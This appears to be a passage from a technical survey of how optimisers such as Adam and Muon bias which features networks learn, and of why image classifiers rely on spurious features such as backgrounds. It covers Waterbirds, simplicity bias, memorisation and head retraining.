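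Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient g and one of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,  w ← w − η m/(√v + ε).

The learning rate is η, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The full method also corrects m and v for starting at zero. If β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, the update is g/|g|, so every weight moves by the same amount and the sign of its gradient determines only the direction. This is sign descent, which theorists often use as a simplified Adam.

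Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam approaches the largest margin in the maximum norm. For example, if the data are the input (2, 1) with the label +1 and its mirror image (−2, −1) with the label −1, the gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent starting from zero gives the first feature twice the weight of the second. Adam divides each weight's step by the size of that weight's gradients, which cancels the factor of two, so it weights the features equally.

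| Method | Direction of the weights | Euclidean margin | Maximum-norm margin | Label for (1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.5 | +1 |
| Adam | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 | −1 |

The first feature is larger in the input, and gradient descent also gives it a larger weight. It therefore contributes four-fifths of the score for (2, 1) under gradient descent, compared with two-thirds under Adam. The two classifiers assign different labels to about a tenth of directions in the plane.

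### How firm Adam's bias is

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires ε to be exactly zero, β₁ to be no larger than β₂, and every entry of the first gradient to be nonzero. The learning rate must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. Each step must also use the whole training set.

Earlier work had shown that Adam with a positive ε eventually approaches the largest Euclidean margin instead, because the gradients become so small that ε dominates the denominator. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) works out how long this takes. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the updates start to resemble those of gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)². For the common setting ε = 10⁻⁸, that is about 340 times a problem-dependent constant. At that point the classifier still has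 nearly the largest maximum-norm margin. Reaching a clearly better Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, so a training run could easily end before then. The late change can improve or worsen predictions on new inputs, depending on the data.

Adam's bias also depends on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the solution with the largest Euclidean margin. Most developers use batches between one example and the full dataset, so even for linear models the maximum-norm result describes how Adam tends to behave under certain settings.

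### Muon and spectral descent

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix G is a sum of terms

G = Σ sₖ qₖ rₖᵀ,

where the rₖ are input directions at right angles to one another, the qₖ are output directions at right angles to one another, and each singular value sₖ is the strength of the connection between a pair. Muon starts from the gradient with momentum and sets all its nonzero singular values to about 1, so that the update is

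W ← W − η Σ qₖ rₖᵀ.

Computing the singular values at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications. Spectral gradient descent is a simplified form of Muon that omits momentum and computes the result exactly.

Suppose the gradient is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its singular directions are (1, 1), with strength 3, and (1, −1), with strength 1.

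| Method | Rows of the update, ignoring sign and learning rate | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Spectral descent | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Sign descent updates every weight by the same magnitude, which here removes the weaker direction from the update, while spectral descent gives the directions equal magnitude. If the gradient were diagonal, the two updates would be identical. Adam therefore behaves more like Muon when the important directions in the data line up with individual weights.

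*Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) shows that, in the linear case, spectral descent also approaches a maximum margin, here in the spectral norm, which measures a matrix by its largest singular value. But this result describes only the end of training, and developers often stop sooner.

### Learning directions in turn or together

The order in which a network learns is easiest to follow in a deep linear network. With two layers, the output is VUx. We assume that the input coordinates are uncorrelated with unit variance, the loss is squared error, and all the weights start very small. VU should then equal the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs, Σ sₖ qₖ rₖᵀ. We use σₖ for the strength the network has learned so far in direction k.

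Under gradient descent with very small steps,

dσₖ/dt = 2σₖ(sₖ − σₖ).

Under gradient descent, σₖ grows exponentially at the rate 2sₖ when it is close to zero, so the time to learn a direction is proportional to 1/sₖ. Growth starts slowly because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights, and both are tiny. Under spectral descent, each layer's strength grows at a constant rate regardless of the gradient's size. The product therefore follows σₖ = min(t², sₖ) and reaches sₖ at time √sₖ. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) derived this result for spectral descent in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*.

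The table gives the learned strengths for two directions with s = 4 and s = 1, where gradient descent starts from σ = 0.001. The learning rate sets the unit of time, so only the order within each method is meaningful.

| Time | Gradient descent, s = 4 | Gradient descent, s = 1 | Spectral descent, s = 4 | Spectral descent, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
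| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 4 | 1 |

At time 2, gradient descent has learned the strong direction and almost nothing of the weak one. This is a simplicity bias, with simplicity measured by rank, because the network passes through solutions that use one direction, then two, and so on. Spectral descent learns the strong and weak directions at the same speed and finishes the weak one first.

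Both methods end at the same function here because the data determine every direction. The order in which the directions grow matters if training stops early, or if several solutions fit the data and the first direction to grow makes the others unnecessary.

Learning all directions at equal speed helps when the weak ones matter. In a classification problem with rare classes, the strength of a class's direction depends on how often the class appears. For a one-layer model with enough classes, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues proved that spectral descent has a lower average loss across classes than gradient descent, and that its lead grows steadily until it has fitted the rarest class. In one of their experiments, 99% of the training images of each digit had that digit's usual colour, and colour was the strongest direction in the data. Models trained with Muon improved on unusually coloured digits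 much earlier in training than models trained with normalised gradient descent or sign descent, both with momentum. Small transformers trained on children's stories learned both rare and frequent words faster with Muon than with SGD or Adam.

### Spurious features on which Adam beat SGD

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with gradient descent on a problem where the best decision boundary is bent. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. In one version the centres were at (−0.375, 0), (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the standard deviation was 0.1 in each coordinate. The first coordinate separates most of the points, and the second helps classify those in the middle.

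In a network with one layer of ReLU units and a fixed head, gradient descent made every unit respond only to the first coordinate, so the boundary was the straight line x₁ = 0. With sign descent, the units that raise the score of the right-hand class split between the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which bent the boundary into 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0. As a unit turns towards the first axis, the second component of its gradient shrinks. Gradient descent then takes ever smaller steps along the second coordinate, while sign descent takes steps of the same size along both.

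The proofs assume unlimited data and a loss that is linear in the output, but the boundaries looked similar with finite data and an ordinary classification loss. Adam was only 0.55 percentage points more accurate in the version above. The useful directions also lie along the coordinate axes or at 45 degrees to them, which suits sign descent. Rotating the data would only rotate gradient descent's solution, but it could change what sign descent learns.

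The gains were sometimes much larger on six benchmarks with spurious features. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the first five and ordinary test accuracy for the last. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, where a group is a combination of core and spurious features, such as a waterbird on a land background.

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Spurious feature | SGD | Adam |
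|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | Car or truck | Handwritten digit | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| CelebA | Blonde hair or not | Gender | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences are related | Negation words | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Mention of a demographic group | 43.7 | 69.6 |
| Boolean features | A function of eight inputs | One other input | 89.6 | 97.9 |

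Adam had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on every dataset, but the differences on Waterbirds and CelebA were smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SGD also had much lower average accuracy (73.0% against 83.7%), so it seems to have trained a worse classifier. This may be partly because the researchers tried two learning rates for Adam on the language datasets but only one for SGD. MultiNLI is better evidence, because average accuracies differed by less than 2 points and worst-group accuracies by almost 13.

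On Dominoes, the SGD and Adam networks both did far worse than guessing on the worst group, so they relied mainly on the digit. Refitting the head on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam, so Adam's feature extractor had learned more about the vehicles, even though its original head made little use of that information. On the Boolean task, Adam's networks learned the spurious input early but then mostly dropped it, while SGD's kept it.

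Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues later included Muon in such a comparison and tuned every optimiser more thoroughly. Muon beat SGD on Dominoes, MultiNLI and CelebA. Adam eventually matched Muon on Dominoes, did about as well on CelebA, and did better on MultiNLI. Adam does not in general learn singular directions in a balanced way, so balanced learning can't be the only way to avoid a spurious feature.

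### A pixel that reverses the order

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that SGD can also be the better choice. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit in MNIST, in a different position for each of the ten digits, so the drawn digit and the pixel both predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network on these images, then tested it on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in another digit's position.

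At the standard pixel intensity, the SGD network relied mainly on the drawn digit, even when trained for ten times as long. The Muon network relied more on the pixel. A linear classifier could recover both features from the last hidden layer of either network. The optimisers therefore led the networks to use the same two features in different proportions.

The researchers then varied the pixel's brightness and compared the highest accuracy each method reached on digits without it. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon when it was bright. This fits the linear theory. A brighter pixel gives the spurious feature a larger singular value, so at some brightness SGD starts to learn the pixel before the digit. Muon learns both at once, which helps when the stronger feature is spurious and hurts when it is the core feature. Adam also did worse than SGD in some cases. When only 90% or 95%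 of the training images had the pixel and the test digits had the wrong pixel, SGD still did better with faint pixels and worse with bright ones.

However, this comparison uses the best moment in training, as judged on images without the pixel. A developer who didn't know that the pixel was spurious would have no such images and might train for longer, by which time both networks rely on the pixel more. So the result is better evidence about the order in which networks learn features than about which optimiser to choose.

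### Sharing a solution across domains

The second main experiment had no spurious feature. A linear network had to map the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed output vectors. The numbers could come from any of seven input domains, each of which encoded them differently, and the output could be in any of seven output domains. Dragutinović and colleagues describe this as a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Every domain had its own encoder and decoder, but all shared a hidden layer, a 64-by-64 matrix.

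Training used only 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output domains, matching each input domain with the output domain of the same number and the next one. SGD also learned to give correct outputs for the other 35 pairs. Spectral descent fitted the 14 training pairs equally well but failed on most of the others.

The hidden layer is large enough for both kinds of solution. If all the encoders translate into a common code, four directions are enough, and any decoder can read any input. But the network could also use four separate directions for each input domain, which takes 28 of the 64 available. Each decoder would then learn to read only the codes of its two training partners. The hidden layer trained with SGD had a rank of about four, while the one trained with spectral descent had a much higher effective rank.

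SGD finds the common code because a direction that many pairs share receives gradient from all of them. This direction therefore grows faster than one used by a single pair, and it removes most of the error before the separate solutions can develop. Spectral descent makes these directions grow at the same speed, so the outcome depends more on the random starting weights.

A similar experiment with a small transformer gave less stable results. The network learned to count round a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was then tested on steps of −2. When trained with SGD, it counted in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but not when trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW. The SGD advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced squared error with the usual classification loss, added layer normalisation or added feed-forward blocks. In each case, neither SGD nor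 Muon learned the new step. Large language models normally have all three features, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

Changing the order of the training data did not help Muon. Switching on the weights one attention head at a time helped AdamW learn the unseen step, though success depended heavily on the learning rate. (Attention heads are the parallel parts of a transformer layer that move information between positions.) The AdamW result supports the idea that learning parts of a network in turn can produce shared solutions, regardless of the optimiser.

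### What decides between the results

*The Rich and the Simple* and *To Use or not to Use Muon* largely agree on what the optimisers do, although they seem to recommend opposite things. In both, SGD concentrates on a few dominant features, while the alternatives spread learning over more of them. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues also say that a preference for simple features can be useful, though their experiments concern cases where it does harm.

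The outcome depends on whether the dominant feature in the training data still works after the shift. On Dominoes, the digit is spurious and easy to learn, so SGD's preference for it is harmful. With a faint added pixel, the drawn digit is both the dominant and the core feature, so the same preference helps. In the routing task, the dominant directions are those that many pairs of domains share, and they also generalise.

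The two studies differ more over what "simple" means. For Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, a simple solution has a decision boundary close to a straight line. For Dragutinović and colleagues, it uses few singular directions, beginning with the strongest. These measures often agree, but they disagree about the faint pixel. A linear classifier could predict the label perfectly from ten pixel positions, whereas recognising handwriting equally well needs a more complicated boundary. The pixel is therefore the simpler feature by the first measure, yet SGD relied more on the digit. In that experiment, a feature's strength in the data predicted SGD's reliance on it better than the shape of the boundary did.

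Feature strength is harder to use for predictions about deep networks. In a linear model, it is a singular value, which one can calculate before training. Dragutinović and colleagues had no such measurement for the convolutional network, so they chose hypothetical strength curves and compared them with the network's outputs on conflicting images. The curves matched the outputs well, but only qualitatively. Rescaling the inputs can also change a feature's strength without changing the information it carries, so which optimiser is better could depend on how a developer prepares the data.

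### Evidence from larger models

Dragutinović and colleagues ran each of their experiments in minutes on a single graphics processor, and say their work leaves open how Muon behaves at larger scale. This question now matters in practice because DeepSeek used Muon to train its V4 language model. According to earlier work cited in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a language model with about a billion parameters needs about 52% as much computation to reach the same loss with Muon as with AdamW.

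For large models, developers mostly choose between AdamW and Muon, because SGD is too unstable at that scale. The toy results are less informative about this choice, because the routing experiment compared SGD with spectral descent, and AdamW failed along with Muon in the circle task.

The best-supported prediction is that Muon learns weak directions better. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes work on text with a few common classes and many rare ones, in which Muon learned the rare classes better than Adam did and the common classes equally well. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) found that a single Muon step lowers the loss more than an Adam step, mainly because it moves in directions where the loss curves upwards less. This curvature advantage grew as the data became more imbalanced.

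There is less evidence on whether Muon also makes large models worse at finding shared structure. Dragutinović and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which GPT-2 models trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorised more than those trained with Adam or SGD. By contrast, *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) argues for the conclusion in its title. Both papers could be right if models trained with Muon store more of everything, including rare details and features that transfer well.

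Switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning can also hurt performance. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that models pretrained with Adam did worse after full fine-tuning with Muon than with Adam. Stronger updates did more damage to pretrained knowledge, and LoRA, which restricts the updates, narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning with SGD caused similar trouble for vision models pretrained with AdamW.

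Step size also complicates comparisons between Muon and AdamW. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Muon's updates to the hidden matrices were about 3.5 times as large as AdamW's, and scaling them to the same size removed the advantage of the standard Muon settings. Unless an experiment controls for step size, some of what looks like a preference for different features may therefore come from larger steps.

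## Why image classifiers rely on backgrounds

Photographs of gulls usually show water, so a classifier can often label a gull correctly from the background alone. Waterbirds, one of the benchmarks in the optimiser comparisons above, measures how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. Networks trained on Waterbirds use the background even though the bird always determines the label and the background only usually matches it.

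### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the dataset from two existing photo collections for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of ocean, lake or forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, water or land.

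| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |

A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of these images correctly but get every image in the two small groups wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four groups, would be 0%. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so there are enough images to measure accuracy on the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set.

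After fine-tuning, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labelled every training image correctly. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. Later studies mostly report worst-group accuracy of 69% to 75% for ordinary training, so a difference of a few points between studies means little.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. With standard settings, this raised worst-group accuracy only to 76.9%. A network that fits every training image has almost no loss on any group, so group DRO has little left to reduce. A much stronger penalty on the weights stopped the networks from fitting every image. Worst-group accuracy then reached 84.6% with group DRO but fell to 21.3% with ordinary training, because misclassifying 56 images barely affects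 the average loss.

Classifiers can also rely on foreground objects when the task is to recognise the background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network to name the background instead of the bird, which made the bird the spurious feature. The network relied on the birds, and its worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, against 73.8% for the usual task.

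### Networks that used only the simplest feature

Networks may rely on whichever feature is simplest. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using datasets designed so that some features are simpler than others. As in the dominoes experiment of Trivedi and colleagues, a feature counts as simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces.

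In one dataset, each example has 50 coordinates before a random rotation, and each coordinate predicts the label perfectly. A single threshold separates the classes on the first coordinate. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. To find which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a coordinate's value in each test example with the value from another randomly chosen example. This breaks the coordinate's link with the label but keeps its values realistic.

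Randomising all 49 complex coordinates left the predictions unchanged, while randomising the simple one reduced accuracy to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates. The same networks learned the complex coordinates perfectly when the simple one was removed, so they had enough capacity and data.

Image networks behaved the same way. On images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, four standard architectures used only the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

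In one experiment, the simple coordinate could predict at most 95% of the labels, while every complex coordinate, now with seven bands, could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate, and their test accuracy was 94% to 95%. Their training accuracy was 98% or more, so they must have fitted most of the examples that the simple coordinate could not predict by using patterns that did not generalize to new examples.

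Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, but the theorem describes the network after only a few steps of training. Simplicity does not explain Waterbirds well. Networks rely on the background when naming the bird and on the bird when naming the background, but if they always chose the simpler of the two features, they would rely on the same one in both tasks.

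### What it costs to memorise the exceptions

A small example shows how a background can win without being simpler. Suppose there are 100 training images with labels +1 and −1. Three kinds of feature describe each image:

- The core feature, the bird, equals the label.
- The background feature equals 3 times the label in 90 images and −3 times the label in the other 10.
- Each image has a private noise coordinate, which is 10 in that image and 0 in every other. It stands for an accident of one photograph, such as the arrangement of a few twigs.

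Gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution. Of all the solutions that give every training image a score of at least 1 for its correct label, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights.

A classifier that uses only the core feature, the bird, needs a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights is 1. A classifier that uses the background needs a weight of ⅓, which adds 0.11 to the sum and gives the 90 ordinary images a score of 1. The 10 exceptions score −1, so each needs another 2 points from its own noise coordinate. That takes a weight of 0.2 per image, which adds 0.04 each, or 0.40 for all ten. The total is 0.51, about half the sum for the classifier that uses the bird.

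The solution with the lowest objective value, 0.30, combines the features. The last two columns show the score for the correct label on new images. The noise coordinates of these images have no weight because those coordinates never appeared in training.

| Solution | Core weight | Background weight | Cost | New image, usual background | New image, wrong background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
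| Background, exceptions memorised | 0 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1 | −1 |
| Cheapest | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.21 |

The simplest solution relies partly on the bird, but the background contributes more to the score, so it still mislabels new birds on the wrong background.

Without the noise coordinates, the classifier would use only the core feature. Let c be the core feature's contribution to the score and b the background's. The ordinary images require c + b ≥ 1 and the exceptions require c − b ≥ 1. Any use of the background makes one of these conditions harder to meet, so the solution with the smallest weights is c = 1 and b = 0, even though the background feature is three times as large. With the noise coordinates, the solution with the smallest weights would still classify new exceptions correctly if 17 or more of the 100 images had the wrong background.

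### Larger models and rare groups

If classifiers rely on the background because of memorisation, models with more capacity to memorise should rely on it more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* when they varied model size. They weighted the training loss so that each group counted equally. On CelebA, the hair-colour dataset, the narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had a worst-group accuracy below 40%, although their average accuracy was higher.

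On Waterbirds, researchers trained linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a frozen network. With weighting, the best classifier used 90 combinations and had a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, while classifiers large enough to fit all the data reached at most 57.6%. Without weighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

In one theoretical model, the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. A classifier that relies on the core feature has to memorise a fixed share of all the images, whereas one that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the exceptions, where that feature doesn't match the label. A large enough linear model provably misclassifies at least two-thirds of the group it does worst on, but the proof covers only cases where exceptions are extremely rare, at most one training example in 2,001. In simulations with 10% exceptions, large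 models also did badly on the worst group. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better on it.

This explanation also accounts for why giving the rare groups more weight does little for a large model, while discarding most of the common images works well. In the 100-image example, weighting the rare images more heavily changes nothing, because the model must still give every image a score of 1. Discarding 80 of the 90 ordinary images leaves ten of each kind, and the solution with the smallest weights then gives the background a weight of zero. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group, about 10 points above the best small network trained on all the data, with nearly the same average accuracy.

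### A perfect core feature and few parameters

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that the problem can occur without a noisy core feature or an overparameterised model. They trained a linear classifier with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. The core feature matched the label every time, and a spurious feature ten times as large matched it 90% of the time. The other 298 coordinates were random noise.

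The classifier fitted every training example, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It classified about 90% of new examples correctly when the spurious feature matched the label, and about 30% when it didn't.

Here, random noise in many dimensions works nearly as well as a private coordinate for each example. The classifier can add the noise vectors of the exceptions, each multiplied by its example's label, and use the sum as weights. This raises the exceptions' scores in proportion to the number of noise coordinates, while the scores of other examples change by random amounts that grow only with the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues proved that, with few enough exceptions and a large enough spurious feature, the maximum-margin classifier depends more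 on the spurious feature than on the core one. Both features are linear, so a preference for linear features over complicated ones can't explain this result.

Their remedy penalises scores above a target, which pushes all the training scores towards the same value. When there are more examples than weights, the only classifier that gives every example the same score is the one that uses just the core feature. This guarantee fails in larger models. In the 100-image example, the solution that memorises the exceptions also gives every training image a score of exactly 1.

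The evidence for deep networks is therefore experimental. On Waterbirds, four losses of this type had worst-group accuracies of 75.9% to 80.5%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. When the researchers tuned every method without group information, the range was 74.5% to 78.7%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training. Each figure averages only two runs, but all four losses also beat ordinary training on CelebA and on a collection of online comments.

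Maximum margin explains well which features a linear classifier uses when they differ in size, but it doesn't fully explain which features deep networks use. A large-margin classifier for the banded data of Shah and colleagues would combine all 50 coordinates, but their networks used only one. In a deep network, which features develop early in training can matter more than margin.

### Whether the core feature is missing or underused

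A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may lack good features for birds, or it may have them but give them too little weight in its classification head. Kirichenko and colleagues first examined this by training ResNet-50s on several versions of Waterbirds and testing each one on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
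|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background recognised birds on grey about as well as the others did. The network in the last row was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned to link forests with landbirds, yet it lost 20 points on the usual images. Some errors on the Waterbirds benchmark may therefore come from unfamiliar clutter rather than a learned association.

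In the second test, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head, a method they call deep feature reweighting. They trained a network in the ordinary way, discarded its head, and fitted a new one on held-out images, with the same number from each group. This is linear probing after full training, the reverse of the order in LP-FT.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, retrained head | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, retrained head |
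|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

A new linear head matched or came close to group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs a group label for every training image. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets because the spurious feature helps with ordinary examples.

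Retraining the head takes little computation, but someone has to know what the spurious feature is, label it in a set of images, and find enough exceptions to balance the groups. The images should also be new to the network. Reusing training images worked less well, probably because the network has memorised the exceptions among them, so their features make the old solution look better than it is. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that almost every competing method also uses group labels, if only to choose its settings. They also cite later work by Qiu and others that removes the need for balanced groups by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss.

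In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues used the same procedure to compare training methods. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO reached 90.6%. With retrained heads, ordinary training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%. Across six datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points once both had retrained heads. So the specialised methods had mainly improved how the head weighted the features, not the features themselves.

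Much of the performance on Waterbirds comes from pretraining. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% with a new head and no fine-tuning on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning it on Waterbirds before fitting the new head raised this only to 92.9%. ConvNeXt, a larger network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, including many of the Waterbirds species, reached 94% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. A ResNet-50 with random starting weights was not competitive. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning, at least for pretrained networks.

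On CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays, training on the target data did improve the features. The X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung, and most of the positive images showed a chest drain, which is part of the treatment. Contrary to the main finding, a new head often brought little improvement on this task, which suggests that the original head already weighted the features about as well as it could.

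### When a new head can recover the core feature

Shah and colleagues found that their networks ignored every complex feature. Kirichenko and colleagues' results seem to contradict this because the two groups measured different parts of the network. Shah and colleagues randomised a feature, which shows whether the output depends on it. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new head, which shows whether the last hidden layer contains information about the feature. A feature can be present in that layer and have almost no effect on the output.

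To compare the two directly, Kirichenko and colleagues returned to joined images. The top half was always a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. The top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. At 100%, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, as Shah and colleagues would predict. Yet a new head could identify digits and clothing in the bottom half with high accuracy, though it was less accurate for cars and trucks. At 95% and 99%, it identified all three kinds almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

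A network is most likely to lack the core feature when the spurious feature never fails in training, the core feature is much more complicated, and the network did not learn it in pretraining. Even a few training images where the spurious feature fails can help, because once the network fits the other images, these exceptions account for most of the remaining loss, and learning the core feature is one way to reduce it.

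Networks can also memorise the training examples that the simple coordinate misclassifies. The networks in Shah and colleagues' noisy experiment seem to have done this, since their output still ignored the banded coordinates. The experiments with joined images don't settle whether a new head could have recovered the bands. It is also unclear how far any of these results extend beyond constructed data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers rely on artificial images partly because they have no general definition of a feature.

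### Shortcut learning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call reliance on a spurious feature "shortcut learning". *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on the spurious feature and its in-distribution test loss, so a shortcut can be useful on familiar data. Choosing a model by ordinary test accuracy can therefore favour the one that relies more on the background.

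Retraining the head has also proved less robust than the original benchmarks suggested. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the images within the rare groups between training and testing. On coloured digits, where colour is the spurious feature, head retraining became much less accurate. On Waterbirds, changing the mix of species in the rare group lowered most methods' worst-group accuracy. Balancing the groups corrects for how rare exceptions are, but what the new head learns still depends on which exceptions are in its data.

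Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked which features a network relied on as it trained on coloured digits. The network learned colour almost at once, and the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased reliance on colour, although the noise was unrelated to the label. The memorisation account predicts this, since noise gives the network more chance patterns it can use to fit the exceptions. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour. In Li and colleagues' theory, this is because training on the full dataset at each step favours the shortcut, while training on small batches favours the core feature. However, the theory assumes that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each feature.

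Another approach is to train several networks to learn different features, so that one might learn the core feature. Shah and colleagues had found that independently trained copies all learned the same simple feature, so the training has to make the networks differ. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, did this by restricting each round of training, and networks from later rounds contained more information about the complex half of joined images. This overcame spurious correlations in simple settings. On harder image tasks, these ensembles did not seem to improve on ordinary ensembles of independently trained networks, though a version that used the similarity score CKA did. Yunis also tried various ways of making the networks differ in language modelling, but none clearly beat an ordinary ensemble on out-of-distribution text.

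Pretraining on more images gives a model better features, as the ConvNeXt results show, but it can also teach the model shortcuts. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searched a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet for features that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it in less biased data. It found that the model associated hummingbirds with bird feeders and freight cars with graffiti, as earlier work based on human inspection had also found. To reduce shortcut learning in robotics, *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) proposes masking the less relevant parts of the camera image.

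For models that handle both images and text, finding the shortcuts is the harder problem. Most detection methods look for groups of images on which a classifier does badly, so they need a defined task with known answers. *SPELUNKA* (2026) calls identifying these models' spurious correlations an unsolved problem, because nobody has a list of them in advance. A balanced dataset like the one used for Waterbirds can only correct a shortcut that someone has already found.

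## Whether image classifiers rely on texture or shape

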